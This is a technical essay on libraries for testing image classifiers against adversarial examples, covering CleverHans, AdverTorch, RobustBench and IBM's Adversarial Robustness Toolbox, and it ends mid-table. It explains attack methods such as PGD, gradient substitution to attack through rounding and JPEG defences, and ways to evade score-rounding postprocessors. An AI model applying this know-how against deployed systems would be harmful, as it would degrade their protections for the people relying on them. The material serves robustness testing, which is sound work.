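A Stack Overflow user, axewang, in *how does convert pytorch model to tf work*, ran a good check on the converter by setting ε to 0 in CleverHans' PyTorch tutorial for MNIST. The attack should then have changed nothing, but accuracy fell from 99.05% to 97.94%, a difference of 111 images if the test used all 10,000 in the standard set. The reply pointed to CleverHans' new PyTorch attacks, which needed no conversion, but didn't explain the drop. Rounding could hardly alter so many predictions, but a counting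 mistake could explain the result. If the script handled images in batches of 128, the last of its 79 batches would hold only 16 images. Counting that batch as full would mean dividing by 10,112 instead of 10,000, which turns 99.05% into 97.95%. The test takes a minute and would expose many faults in a chain of wrappers.

CleverHans 3.0, released in November 2018, added "partial PyTorch support", in the words of its release notes. According to the same notes, as reproduced by Safety CLI, many attacks had become stronger, and users should not compare results from version 2 with results from version 3. Version 3.0.1 then fixed a bug in how PGD handled its epsilon. Robustness figures could therefore differ between two versions of the library even on the same framework. The developers responded by asking users to report the exact version, the attack and all its settings.

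### Version 4 and its three folders

In 2019 the developers announced that CleverHans would have separate code for JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2. The plan is recorded in a copy of the project's README file indexed by Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. Each framework was to have its own folder of attacks and tests, but a defence needed an authoritative version in only one of the three.

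CleverHans 3.1 was the last version to support TensorFlow 1, and it included trial versions of attacks for the three newer systems. Version 4.0.0, released in 2021, dropped TensorFlow 1, but according to the release note, the old attacks are still available in a separate directory.

The rewrite also removed most of the old interface. IRT SystemX's *advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans package* shows the newer style in PyTorch attack code that another project labels as CleverHans. The fast gradient method is a plain function, which takes a callable that returns logits, a batch of images, an epsilon, a norm and a few options, and returns the altered images. It uses no `Model` class, session or stored graph. This became possible because all three frameworks can run code eagerly, so the versions for different frameworks can look much alike even though they share no code.

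CleverHans implements the fast gradient method and PGD for JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2. The PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 folders also have the Carlini–Wagner attack and SPSA, but the JAX folder does not. According to the README reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the developers are concentrating on PyTorch and would welcome contributions for the other two frameworks. One tutorial uses MNIST with JAX and TensorFlow 2, and the other uses CIFAR-10 with PyTorch and TensorFlow 2, so no official example runs the same experiment in all three.

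CleverHans gives defences much less attention than attacks. The README mentions a folder for defences but names none. The tutorials for the TensorFlow 1 version taught adversarial training, whereas the descriptions of the current ones mention only ordinary training and attacks. CleverHans offers little help with Muppidi's complaint that defences don't move between frameworks.

The project is now dormant. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository last changed on 10 April 2024 and had no commits in the latest year covered. The package still had about 1,700 downloads a month. According to the README, the developers test against Python 3.6, JAX 0.2, PyTorch 1.7 and TensorFlow 2.4, all several years old. CleverHans' *mnist tutorial* for JAX imports two modules from `jax.experimental`, which is reserved for unfinished features. JAX's developers have since moved both modules, so on a current version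 the tutorial fails when it tries to import them.

Separate code takes a lot of work to maintain because each framework changes on its own schedule. CleverHans also had too few people to do that work. Goodfellow and Papernot made about half of its 2,476 commits, and both later handed the project over to a laboratory at the University of Toronto. The maintainers discourage new tutorials because each one repeats a lot of code that someone must then test and maintain indefinitely. The same reasoning applies to writing an attack three times, once for each framework.

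### The case for PyTorch alone

The research lab RBC Borealis wrote AdverTorch for PyTorch, the framework its team used. The lab says the team had only CleverHans and Foolbox to work with when it began studying robustness in 2017. CleverHans required TensorFlow, whose static graphs made attacks hard for newcomers to understand. Foolbox was slow because it attacked images one at a time, and it lacked PGD and the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack.

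*advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) gives three aims: a consistent interface, short reference code, and attacks fast enough to run inside a training loop. The core of its fast gradient sign method, for example, takes only eight lines, which a reader can follow from top to bottom in the order they run.

Speed matters most for adversarial training. AdverTorch's example uses PGD with 40 steps for each batch, or 40,000 steps for 1,000 batches. The library runs all of them in PyTorch on the graphics processor, with no copying in between. The AdverTorch paper gives no timings against other libraries, so its argument is based on the design, not on a measured gain.

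The library is flexible even though it supports only one framework. Each attack has three parts: a `predict` function, a loss, and a `perturb` method that changes the input. The method requires only that the loss accept whatever `predict` returns, so PGD and an attack on a network's inner layers can share one loop. For the inner-layer attack, `predict` returns the values at the chosen layer, and the loss is their squared distance from the values for another image. With a suitable loss, a user can also search for a single perturbation that misleads both one model's classification and another model's inner layer. By default the loss is a sum over the batch instead of an average, so gradients do not shrink as the batch grows.

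AdverTorch also makes it easy to attack through a defence. Its preprocessing defences, which include a JPEG filter, rounding to fewer pixel levels and several kinds of smoothing, are PyTorch modules, so a user can place one in front of the network and attack the combination as a single model. JPEG compression and rounding would normally mask the gradient, so the library includes a wrapper that substitutes another function on the backward pass. For example, rounding to 16 levels between 0 and 1 turns a pixel of 0.43 into 0.40. The true derivative is zero, because a tiny change in the pixel does not change the rounded value. If the user substitutes the identity function, the attack treats the derivative as 1, and the gradient reaches the pixel.

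Ding and colleagues regarded robust training as the most effective protection but did not turn it into library functions. They wrote that the methods were not standardised and came in variants that were hard to break into modules. They planned example scripts instead, and the first release had one, for adversarial training on MNIST. RBC Borealis presents this as a small change to an ordinary script, but the code it prints for generating the adversarial batches comes from the test loop and updates no weights. Ding and colleagues supported only PyTorch and still could not find a general interface for robust training, so differences between frameworks are only part of what makes training defences hard to share.

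Other groups also built toolkits for PyTorch, with different contents. *Torchattacks* (2020) presents a collection of attacks. Its package page describes a demonstration of a transfer attack, which makes adversarial images with one CIFAR-10 model, saves them as a dataset and tries them on another model. The saved images are arrays of numbers, so after a simple change of file format they could be used against a model from any framework. This makes the attack framework-neutral with little extra work, though a transferred attack is usually weaker than one that uses the target's own gradients.

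*DeepRobust* (2020) describes a library of attacks and defences. The library covers graphs as well as images, as the survey *Trustworthy AI* (2021) points out. Graph models classify items by their connections, such as papers by their citations, and an attacker may add or remove connections instead of adjusting pixels. The small steps and clipping usually used in image attacks do not carry over directly, because a connection is either present or absent. Supporting a new type of data is already a lot of work, and supporting several frameworks would add to it.

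AdvLib (Adversarial Library) focuses on attacks. Its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists PyTorch 1.8 or later as a requirement. The entry also labels each attack by whether it keeps the change to the input within a fixed limit or seeks the smallest change that succeeds, which helps users avoid comparing two different kinds of result.

### RobustBench, AutoAttack and an adapter in the other direction

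AutoAttack has become the standard robustness test for image classifiers under a fixed perturbation budget. It runs four attacks in turn: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and a score-based black-box attack that alters square patches. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and the model's robust accuracy is the share of all test images that survive all four. The user chooses the norm and epsilon, and the standard version fixes nearly everything else. This removes most of the differences in default settings that make results from separate libraries hard to compare.

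*RobustBench* (2020) presents a benchmark that combines AutoAttack with a public leaderboard and a collection of downloadable trained models. Because its defences are already trained, other researchers can use them without running adversarial training themselves, but they do not get a training method for their own framework. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, but criticises it for listing only robust models, with no ordinary ones to show how much accuracy on clean images they gave up.

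AutoAttack is written for PyTorch, but it can test TensorFlow models through an adapter. Hugging Face's *utils tf2*, a copy of the adapter's code, reverses CleverHans' earlier method. A small class wraps a Keras model, converts its TensorFlow output to NumPy and then to a PyTorch tensor, and checks the channel order. The model must not have a final softmax, because the attack needs logits. This version always moves the converted tensor to an Nvidia graphics processor, so it fails on a machine without one.

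In 2018, people with PyTorch models needed an adapter to present their models to TensorFlow so they could use the attacks they wanted. A few years later the field had changed, and people with TensorFlow models needed an adapter instead.

### How much PyTorch's lead settles

Library developers' choices are good evidence that PyTorch dominates this kind of research. AdverTorch, Torchattacks, DeepRobust, AdvLib and RobustBench all use it, and CleverHans gives it priority. SecML once had code to run TensorFlow attacks on PyTorch models, but the newer SecML-Torch is for PyTorch only. Its *Import Pre-trained Models* shows it wrapping ordinary networks and RobustBench's models in the same class. The trend extends beyond robustness. Hugging Face dropped TensorFlow and JAX from version 5 of Transformers, its widely used library of pretrained models.

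This argument is nearly decisive for a researcher who wants to compare a new defence with published ones. The researcher can choose the framework, the published models are in PyTorch, and a neutral library adds a layer of code where mistakes can go unnoticed. Reviewers will also expect AutoAttack on PyTorch.

But someone testing an existing model cannot choose its framework. A company may have a TensorFlow model that has been in service for years and not want to retrain it. In the PyTorch forum thread *Exactly same networks in PyTorch and Tensorflow*, a user needed identical trained networks in both frameworks because some of the attacks to be compared were in one framework and some in the other. The advice was to write the network again. That is possible, but attacks on the copy are a reliable test of the original only if the two match in every detail, including padding, batch normalisation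 constants and channel order. A deployed system may also run a converted or compressed version of the network, and testing the research version can miss weaknesses that the conversion introduced.

JAX is a current framework, but few tools are written for it. CleverHans covers only the basic attacks and has not kept up with JAX's changes. JAX users can write PGD themselves in a few lines, but CleverHans was supposed to replace home-made attacks like these.

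PyTorch's popularity is irrelevant to models based on decision trees, which are common with tabular data such as loan applications. A tree compares inputs with thresholds, so its output stays constant until a value crosses one and then jumps. The input gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD, which relies on that gradient, does not work. Testing these models requires a black-box attack or one designed for trees, and ART supports both.

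The strength of these objections depends on whether the user wants to move an attack or a defence to another framework. An adapter of a few dozen lines is enough for most attacks, and slow copying is tolerable in a test that runs once. Defences are harder to move, because a TensorFlow team can borrow AutoAttack to test its model but cannot put AdverTorch's smoothing filter into its product without rewriting the filter or running PyTorch alongside TensorFlow. For adversarial training, the team can generate the examples through an adapter, but it must write the rest of the training procedure itself, and the copying slows every step.

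## Wrapping the model: IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Whereas CleverHans has separate attack code for each framework, ART puts the differences between frameworks into a wrapper around the model.

IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART v0.1)* lists seven attacks and six defences, and the early code included hard-coded network designs. A later release in 2018 removed those designs, introduced a shared `Classifier` interface and added PyTorch. According to the release notes, which Safety CLI reproduces, this release "makes ART framework-independent".

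### The wrapper classes

Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.4.0*, describe an early design with one base class for all models. It has five main methods:

- `predict` returns the model's scores for a batch of inputs.
- `fit` trains the model.
- `loss_gradient` returns the derivative of the loss with respect to each input.
- `class_gradient` returns the derivative of each class score with respect to each input.
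- `get_activations` returns the output of a chosen inner layer.

The wrapper also records the valid input range, the input shape, the number of classes and the position of the colour channels. It takes and returns data as NumPy arrays.

A single base class suited neural networks but few other models. A random forest, for example, has no layers and no useful gradient, so it could not support all five methods. Version 1.0, released in 2019, therefore kept a small base class and moved the other methods into separate classes that a wrapper can add, according to the release notes that Safety CLI reproduces.

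| Class | What it supplies | Models | A tool that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | `predict`, `fit` | All | HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack |
| Gradients | `loss_gradient`, `class_gradient` | Neural networks, logistic regression, some others | Fast gradient sign method |
| Neural network | `get_activations`, layer names, channel order | Neural networks | Feature adversaries, an attack on inner layers |
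| Decision trees | `get_trees` | Trees and tree ensembles | A method that verifies the robustness of tree ensembles |

Snyk's *How to use the art.classifiers.classifier.ClassifierGradients function in art* reproduces code from this period. In that code, the PyTorch wrapper combines the base, gradient and neural-network classes. The wrapper for logistic regression in scikit-learn, a Python library of mostly simpler models, includes the gradient class but not the neural-network one.

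Scikit-learn has no automatic differentiation, so ART's developers had to write its gradients by hand. For logistic regression with weight vector *w_k* and probability *p_k* for each class *k*, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

`∇ₓL = Σ_k p_k w_k − w_y`

This gradient is the average of the weight vectors, weighted by the probabilities, minus the weight vector of the correct class. Other models have more complicated formulas that are easy to get wrong. According to notes reproduced by Safety CLI, the gradient formula for one type of support-vector machine (a classifier that compares an input with selected training examples) was missing a square until version 1.5.3. Checking the formula against measured gradients would have exposed the mistake.

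### How an attack states what it needs

When a user creates an attack, it checks the wrapper's classes. For example, the universal perturbation attack looks for one change that fools a model on many images. In the code that Snyk reproduces, this attack raises an error unless the model is a neural network and supplies gradients. Logistic regression has gradients but fails the check because it isn't a neural network. The error appears before the attack starts, which is much better than running a weak attack that makes the model look robust.

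A query-only attack can use `BlackBoxClassifier`, which needs a Python function that takes an array and returns predicted classes, along with the input shape and the number of classes. The API reference for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists no gradient methods for this wrapper, and the wrapper's `fit` method raises an error.

The wrapper also accepts a stored table of inputs and predicted labels in place of the function. Such a table could suit an inference attack on a fixed set of records. It does not work for an ordinary evasion attack, because it lacks the inputs that the attack creates.

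The wrapper class an attack requires doesn't always match the access to the model it needs. Square Attack only queries the model, but since version 1.5.2 it has required a neural-network wrapper. The developers added `BlackBoxClassifierNeuralNetwork` in the same release so that a plain function could meet this requirement. This wrapper has a setting for channel order, which Square Attack needs to place squares on an image correctly.

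Attacks interact with a model only through its wrapper's methods, so adding a second wrapper can change how the first behaves. Version 1.0 had a wrapper that replaced the true gradient with an estimate made by querying the model, which let a user run the fast gradient sign method against a model that returns only scores, without changing the attack's code. Another wrapper averaged predictions and gradients over many random transformations of the input, which helps against randomised defences. A tester needs to know which wrappers are in use, because the same attack with the same epsilon can use exact gradients in one test and rough estimates in another.

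### One call to the fast gradient sign method

In this example, `net` is a PyTorch network that sorts colour photographs into 1,000 classes, and `images` is a NumPy array.

```
wrapped = PyTorchClassifier(model=net, loss=loss_fn,
                            input_shape=(3, 224, 224),
                            nb_classes=1000, clip_values=(0, 1))
attack = FastGradientMethod(estimator=wrapped, eps=0.03)
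x_adv = attack.generate(x=images)
```

For a Keras network, only the first statement changes:

```
wrapped = KerasClassifier(model=net, clip_values=(0, 1))
```

The Keras wrapper needs fewer arguments because it requires a compiled model, which already has a loss and a known shape. The images must still be in each network's input layout, because ART doesn't rearrange them.

The table follows the call when the network is on a GPU and the user supplies no labels.

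| Step | PyTorch model | Keras model | Location of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attack calls `predict` | The wrapper turns the images into a tensor and runs the network | The wrapper passes the images to Keras's prediction routine | Main memory to GPU |
| 2. The wrapper returns the scores | It converts the output tensor to NumPy | Keras returns a NumPy array | GPU to main memory |
| 3. The attack picks a label for each image | It takes the class with the highest score | The same | Main memory |
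| 4. The attack calls `loss_gradient` | The wrapper makes a tensor with gradient tracking on | The wrapper feeds the images to a gradient function it has already built | Main memory to GPU |
| 5. The framework computes the gradient | `backward()` fills in the image's gradient | TensorFlow evaluates the function | GPU |
| 6. The wrapper returns the gradient | It copies the gradient to NumPy | The function returns a NumPy array | GPU to main memory |
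| 7. The attack changes the images | It takes the sign, multiplies by ε, adds and clips | The same | Main memory |

Data leaves the GPU at steps 2 and 6. If the user supplies labels, the attack can skip the first three steps, and data leaves the GPU only once. In PyTorch, this transfer requires an explicit command. In ART code from early 2019, which the collection mlcodepatterns reproduces, `.cpu().numpy()` moves the gradient to main memory after a backward pass and converts it to a NumPy array.

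Steps 3 and 7 use the same NumPy code for both models. PGD repeats steps 4 to 7 and adds a projection, also in NumPy.

The Keras wrapper builds its gradient function in advance because it was designed in the era of static graphs. When ART 1.0 added support for TensorFlow 2, its Keras wrapper worked only with eager execution turned off. The developers wrote a separate TensorFlow 2 wrapper for eager models. A Keras network on TensorFlow 2 could therefore use either wrapper, and the choice affects which version of an attack runs.

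### The cost of copying

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 0.6 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so a batch of 32 takes up about 19 megabytes. Each PGD step copies the batch to the GPU and copies back a gradient of the same size, which comes to about 1.5 gigabytes over 40 steps. At a transfer rate of 10 gigabytes per second, the copying would take about 0.15 seconds in total, or about 4 milliseconds per step.

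A large image network may need tens of milliseconds to compute the gradient for such a batch, so the copying adds modestly to the total. The NumPy arithmetic may add more, because the CPU goes through 4.8 million values several times in each step. With a small network for handwritten digits, the GPU finishes so quickly that the conversions and arithmetic can take most of the time.

Class gradients are a bigger problem because, with 1,000 classes, `class_gradient` returns 1,000 gradients for each image. That is about 600 megabytes per image, or 19 gigabytes for a batch of 32. The method therefore lets an attack request the gradient for a single class. In version 1.3.3, the developers changed CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from gradients, to compute only the class gradients it needed. Safety CLI's *Adversarial-robustness-toolbox* reports a speed-up of about fourfold.

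Until version 1.3.0, ART's PyTorch wrapper was slow partly for a reason unrelated to NumPy: it prepared for a gradient computation even when the user wanted only a prediction. Turning this off made predictions about twice as fast or better, according to notes that Safety CLI reproduces. Safety CLI also records that version 1.11.1 removed a redundant conversion to NumPy from the wrapper's prediction method. ART's slowness is therefore weak evidence that wrappers in general are slow.

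The developers have relaxed the NumPy rule in places. `get_activations` can return the framework's own tensor if the user asks, and in version 1.4.2 the gradient method of one PyTorch object detector began to accept PyTorch tensors. In version 1.5, the PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 wrappers began to join preprocessing steps written in those frameworks to the model, so that one backward pass covers both. Steps written in NumPy still run separately.

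### Attacks written for one framework

Version 1.3.0 brought the biggest change to the original design. The developers kept NumPy attacks for use with every framework but also allowed implementations specific to one framework, which need to work only with that framework's wrappers. They explained in the release notes that these implementations can be faster and more accurate, and that the inventors of an attack can contribute their original code without translating it into NumPy.

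That release added PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 versions of PGD. A user normally creates the general `ProjectedGradientDescent` class, which chooses a version based on the wrapper. A TensorFlow 2 wrapper gets the TensorFlow version, but the same network in the Keras wrapper gets the NumPy version.

The PyTorch version also needs all preprocessing to run in PyTorch. If the user adds a NumPy preprocessing step, the attack falls back to the NumPy version. To let some NumPy tools, including MP3 compression, work with PyTorch attacks, the developers added small PyTorch wrappers around them in version 1.7.1, according to Safety CLI. ART's original wrappers were for making framework models work with NumPy attacks.

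The adversarial patch attack shows why accuracy can improve. The attack designs a patch that fools a model when someone places it in a scene. During the attack, the program rotates and resizes the patch at random and puts it on many images. If *p* is the patch and *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the finished image *x* with respect to the patch, then

`∇_p L = Jᵀ ∇ₓL`

The wrapper supplies only `∇ₓL`, the gradient with respect to the finished image. The NumPy version estimates the patch's gradient by undoing the rotation and resizing on `∇ₓL`. The result is approximate because a rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on another pixel. The TensorFlow version keeps the patch, the transformation and the network in one computation, so automatic differentiation can differentiate through all three. The release notes describe its gradients as more accurate than the NumPy version's.

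However, the versions have developed differently. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion*, the NumPy patch attack supports only targeted attacks. The PyTorch version can also run untargeted ones, imitate a change of perspective, fix the patch in one place and make it round or square. The TensorFlow version can run untargeted attacks but has no settings for perspective or position. The developers changed the TensorFlow version's default optimiser in version 1.6 because a different one performed better. ART's adversarial patch attack may therefore differ in strength between frameworks.

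The composite attack, added in ART 1.17.0, exists only for PyTorch. It combines small pixel changes with transformations such as rotation and shifts in hue or brightness. The attack must calculate how the loss changes with the angle or hue, but the wrapper's gradient covers only changes in pixel values. A NumPy version would need a hand-written derivative for every transformation, whereas PyTorch computes these derivatives automatically.

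The front page of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation shows how uneven the coverage has become. The table lists some of the attacks that have versions for one framework.

| Attack | Shared version | PyTorch version | TensorFlow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feature adversaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imperceptible attack on speech recognition | Yes | Yes | No |
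| Composite attack | No | Yes | No |
| Adversarial texture, against object tracking | No | Yes | No |
| Malware gradient descent | No | No | Yes |

Most evasion attacks still have only one version, shared across frameworks, so TensorFlow users have many to choose from, but newer work tends to be for PyTorch. Trusted-AI's *Releases*, the release notes on the project's GitHub page, list new training methods for PyTorch alone in versions 1.15, 1.16 and 1.17.

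### What this does to neutrality

ART's wrapper interface is still neutral, but some attacks now have separate versions for different frameworks, as in CleverHans, and the developers have to fix each version separately. In version 1.5.1, for instance, they changed the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of PGD so that a model that overwrites its input would not alter the user's images. The NumPy version already had this protection.

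In version 1.15.0, the developers fixed a bug in the PyTorch version of PGD, which failed to move a tensor to the right device. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.1* records a fix for another missing transfer in the same attack. The NumPy version could not have had this kind of bug because its data stays in main memory.

Mistakes in the wrappers can also make an attack less accurate without raising an error. Since version 1.6, ART has set each model to training or inference mode automatically, which removes a common mistake. But one PyTorch wrapper for object detectors did not freeze batch normalisation when it computed gradients, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.19.2*. This made the gradients inaccurate, and repeated tests gradually altered the model. Version 1.14.1 fixed an error in an attack, where a new loss function had taken the predictions and labels in the wrong order.

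On balance, the developers were right to allow framework-specific attacks. Without them, PyTorch and TensorFlow users would have slower attacks and a less accurate patch attack, and users of other frameworks would gain nothing. Testers can also use the remaining NumPy versions to check the framework-specific ones. With a PyTorch model, for example, they can call `ProjectedGradientDescentNumpy` directly and compare its results with those of the PyTorch version. If the results differ by more than random starts would explain, one of the versions probably has a bug.

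Users need to report the ART version as well as the attack's name, because in version 1.5 the developers changed how all their PGD implementations handle random restarts. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, the first restart fools it on images 1 to 5, and the second fools it on images 4 to 7. Earlier versions kept only the results of the more successful restart, so robust accuracy was 50%. Since the change, ART has kept the successes from every restart, which gives 30%.

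ART's `AutoAttack` differs from the version used for RobustBench, despite the shared name. By default, it uses DeepFool in place of that version's search for the smallest change. It also includes ordinary PGD. Its results therefore don't belong on the RobustBench leaderboard.

In version 1.6, PGD and the fast gradient sign method also began replacing undefined gradient values with zero and logging a warning, so users don't lose a long run. The attack doesn't change the affected pixels in that step, so a tester who ignores the warning may overestimate the model's robustness. The same release allowed an epsilon of exactly zero, so users can run the check that exposed the discrepancy in CleverHans' PyTorch tutorial.

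### Growth from 2018 to 2020

ART gained support for PyTorch and then MXNet within months of its launch. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* announced support for all four frameworks, along with a defence against poisoned training data. The first PyTorch wrapper did not support GPUs, but a later release added GPU support. Users initially had to install every supported framework to import ART, until the developers fixed the problem. Version 1.3.0 added an install option for each framework.

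Version 1.0 extended ART beyond neural networks to scikit-learn's classifiers, three libraries for boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and GPy, a library for Gaussian processes. Coverage was again uneven. ART could run black-box attacks on all of scikit-learn's classifiers and on the boosted trees, but white-box attacks only on a few scikit-learn models and GPy. The wrapper design made this expansion possible, because a shared interface for tensors would have been little help with a decision tree.

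In version 1.3.0, the developers replaced the `Classifier` interface with a broader one called `Estimator`, which also covers tasks such as object detection. ART moved to the Linux Foundation's AI and data foundation in July 2020. Version 1.4 followed later that year.

According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, version 1.4 was the first time one library covered evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks. The notes for version 1.3.0 had already made almost the same claim, but 1.4 added membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data. IBM demonstrated this on a random forest rather than a neural network. Many extraction and inference attacks need only a model's predictions, so the small base class is enough for them.

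IBM presented ART's support for several frameworks as a way "to prevent users from getting locked into a framework". The claim holds for testing, at least with the shared attacks, but is less convincing for training, where the wrappers hide fewer of the differences between frameworks. A user reported on GitHub that adversarial training failed with a Keras model because ART and Keras used different names for the number of training rounds. The TensorFlow 2 wrapper had no default training routine until version 1.15.0, so users had to write their own.

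### Contraction and maintenance

ART later dropped two of the frameworks it had supported in 2018. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records that version 1.20.0, released in 2025, removed MXNet and TensorFlow 1 along with the tools that existed only for them. Few people still needed either framework, and the Apache Software Foundation had already retired MXNet. Still, the removal shows a weakness of framework-specific tools, since an attack written in TensorFlow 1 is lost when support for that framework ends, while one written in NumPy still works with the remaining frameworks.

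The documentation is out of date. In June 2026 its front page still listed MXNet and TensorFlow 1 as supported, and it had an entry for the MXNet wrapper. MXNet users need version 1.19.2 or older.

The front page does not list JAX among the supported libraries, although the package has an experimental wrapper for it. The wrapper design makes basic support fairly easy to add. The central method needs only a few lines, where `loss_at` is the model's loss as a function of the images and labels:

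```
def loss_gradient(self, x, y):
    g = jax.grad(self.loss_at)(x, y)
    return np.asarray(g)
```

With this and a few similar methods, a JAX user could run ART's NumPy attacks, but not the PyTorch or TensorFlow versions.

Keras 3 is harder to wrap because it can run on different backends. ART's reference page lists Keras models without naming a version, and the Keras wrapper dates from the static-graph period, so it may not work with Keras 3. On a TensorFlow backend, the TensorFlow 2 wrapper is more promising because it accepts any callable model. On a PyTorch backend, a Keras 3 model is also a PyTorch module, so the PyTorch wrapper may accept it. In either case, the user should check a few gradients numerically before trusting a result. `BlackBoxClassifier` should work with any backend, but only for attacks that need only predictions.

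Development has slowed. On 20 June 2026, pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, listed version 1.20.1 of 7 July 2025 as the latest release. A gap of more than eleven months is unusual for the project, since releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counts 67 releases, an average of one about every five weeks. In June 2026, the directory OpenTrain listed 12 December 2025 as the date of the last change to the code repository for the paper by Nicolae and colleagues.

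People still use ART much more than CleverHans. It had 27,716 downloads in the 30 days before 20 June 2026, roughly 16 times CleverHans' monthly figure, though the ART count includes downloads by automated software tests. Version 1.20.1 accounted for 63% of the last quarter's downloads. Many of the others were versions that still support MXNet and TensorFlow 1.

The slow pace also matters for security. releasealert.dev lists three critical vulnerabilities in versions up to and including 1.20.1, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. All three are in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs on clusters of computers. Two let an attacker run code by putting it into settings such as the loss function or the input range. The third does the same through a malicious model file. The latest release in June 2026 was still affected. People who use only ART's wrappers and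 attacks do not run this component, but those who use the Kubeflow scripts are at risk if they accept settings or models from strangers.

### Systems that use ART

Several evaluation systems use ART for their attacks. Two Six Technologies, a US defence contractor, developed Armory to run repeatable tests for GARD, a now-finished US military research programme on defences. Microsoft's Counterfit let users run ART and other attack libraries from one command line, but Microsoft later turned to PyRIT, a tool for testing generative models. NIST's Dioptra, a testbed that records each experiment so that others can repeat it, also uses ART. NIST released Dioptra's first full version after the other two projects had slowed.

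A newer example is HEART, a library that adapts ART for JATIC, a US Defense Department programme for testing AI. Its documentation was still online in July 2026. In heart-library's *Source code for heart_library.estimators.classification.pytorch*, a classifier extends ART's PyTorch wrapper, so this part of HEART works only with PyTorch models.

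## Defences in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and how far they carry over

Defences are harder to share than attacks, but they were central to ART from the start. In 2018, IBM Research said that ART differed from similar projects mainly in its focus on defences and on combining them.

ART has five types of defence. Preprocessors change the inputs, postprocessors change the scores the model returns, and trainers retrain the model. Transformers build a new model from an existing one and are unrelated to the neural-network architecture of the same name. Detectors flag suspicious data. ART also has certification methods, which prove that no change below a certain size can alter a prediction.

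The table shows the number of methods in ART's documentation, grouped by the wrappers they accept. A method with versions for several frameworks counts once.

| Type | Methods | Any wrapper | Any wrapper with gradients or layers | PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 only | One framework only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessors | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 (TensorFlow) |
| Postprocessors | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
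| Trainers | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 (PyTorch) |
| Transformers | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 (Keras) |
| Detectors | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Certification | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 (PyTorch) |
| Total | 46 | 23 | 8 | 4 | 11 |

The certification row covers randomised smoothing, along with three variants that Trusted-AI's release notes list for both frameworks. It also covers DeepZ and interval bound propagation, which calculate bounds on a network's outputs.

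Half of the methods (23) work with any wrapper, and 19 of these only process the model's inputs or output scores. By contrast, six of the nine trainers work only with PyTorch. The two TensorFlow preprocessors in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) module *art.defences.preprocessor*, InverseGAN and DefenseGAN, use a generator network to rebuild each input without the perturbation. Both need a session object from TensorFlow 1, which ART stopped supporting in version 1.20.0, so their entries may be out of date.

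### Filters on inputs and outputs

Feature squeezing is a typical preprocessor. It stores each pixel with fewer bits, so that small changes disappear. For pixels between 0 and 1 and a bit depth of *b*, Nicolae and colleagues give the formula

`x ← floor(x · (2^b − 1)) / (2^b − 1)`

With four bits, a pixel can take 16 values, each 1/15 apart. The filter needs nothing from the framework, so ART implements it in NumPy. The user passes it to the wrapper along with the mean and standard deviation for normalisation:

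```
squeeze = FeatureSqueezing(clip_values=(0, 1), bit_depth=4)
wrapped = PyTorchClassifier(..., preprocessing_defences=[squeeze],
                            preprocessing=(0.5, 0.25))
```

To make a prediction, the wrapper applies the defences in the order listed, normalises the result and runs the model. To compute a gradient, it works backwards:

1. The framework computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the normalised input.
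2. The wrapper divides this gradient by the standard deviation.
3. The wrapper passes it to each defence's `estimate_gradient` method, starting with the last defence.

Code reproduced by Snyk shows that the wrapper for scikit-learn's logistic regression does the same with its hand-written gradient. Even ART's black-box wrappers accept a list of defences, so a tester can include the filter in an attack that only queries the model.

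This filter shows why ART moved defences ahead of normalisation in version 1.0, a change that Safety CLI records. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, normalised pixels run from −2 to 2. Values 1/15 apart divide that range into 60 steps instead of 15, so the filter removes much less detail. A standard deviation of 0.5 would give 30 steps. Since the change, the filter has used 15 steps for every model.

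Each preprocessor also has one setting that controls whether it runs during training and another for prediction. By default, five of the 16, including those that smooth labels and add Gaussian noise, run only during training. According to later release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, the developers changed the JPEG defence to run during prediction by default; anyone who had relied on the old default was testing the model without the filter.

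Postprocessors are as easy to move between frameworks. ART's *art.defences.postprocessor* lists five, which round the scores, add noise to them or otherwise limit what the scores reveal. The wrapper leaves postprocessors out of gradient calculations, so they cannot mask the gradient from a white-box attack, but they do affect attacks that query the model for scores. If an attacker changes one pixel slightly, the probability of the correct class might fall from 0.9312 to 0.9310. Rounded to three decimal places, ART's default, both values are 0.931, and the attacker learns nothing about that pixel. The attacker can avoid this by changing the pixel more or by using a decision-based attack.

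### Gradients through a step that has none

Feature squeezing is a form of rounding, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and it masks the gradient.

The two-input model from the normalisation example shows the effect. In terms of the raw inputs, its logit is 8*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ − 2. The table shows the results of attacking this model with four-bit squeezing in front of it, using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.12 on the input (0.61, 0.42), whose true class is 1.

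| Case | Loss gradient given to the attack | Input after the attack | After squeezing | Logit | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
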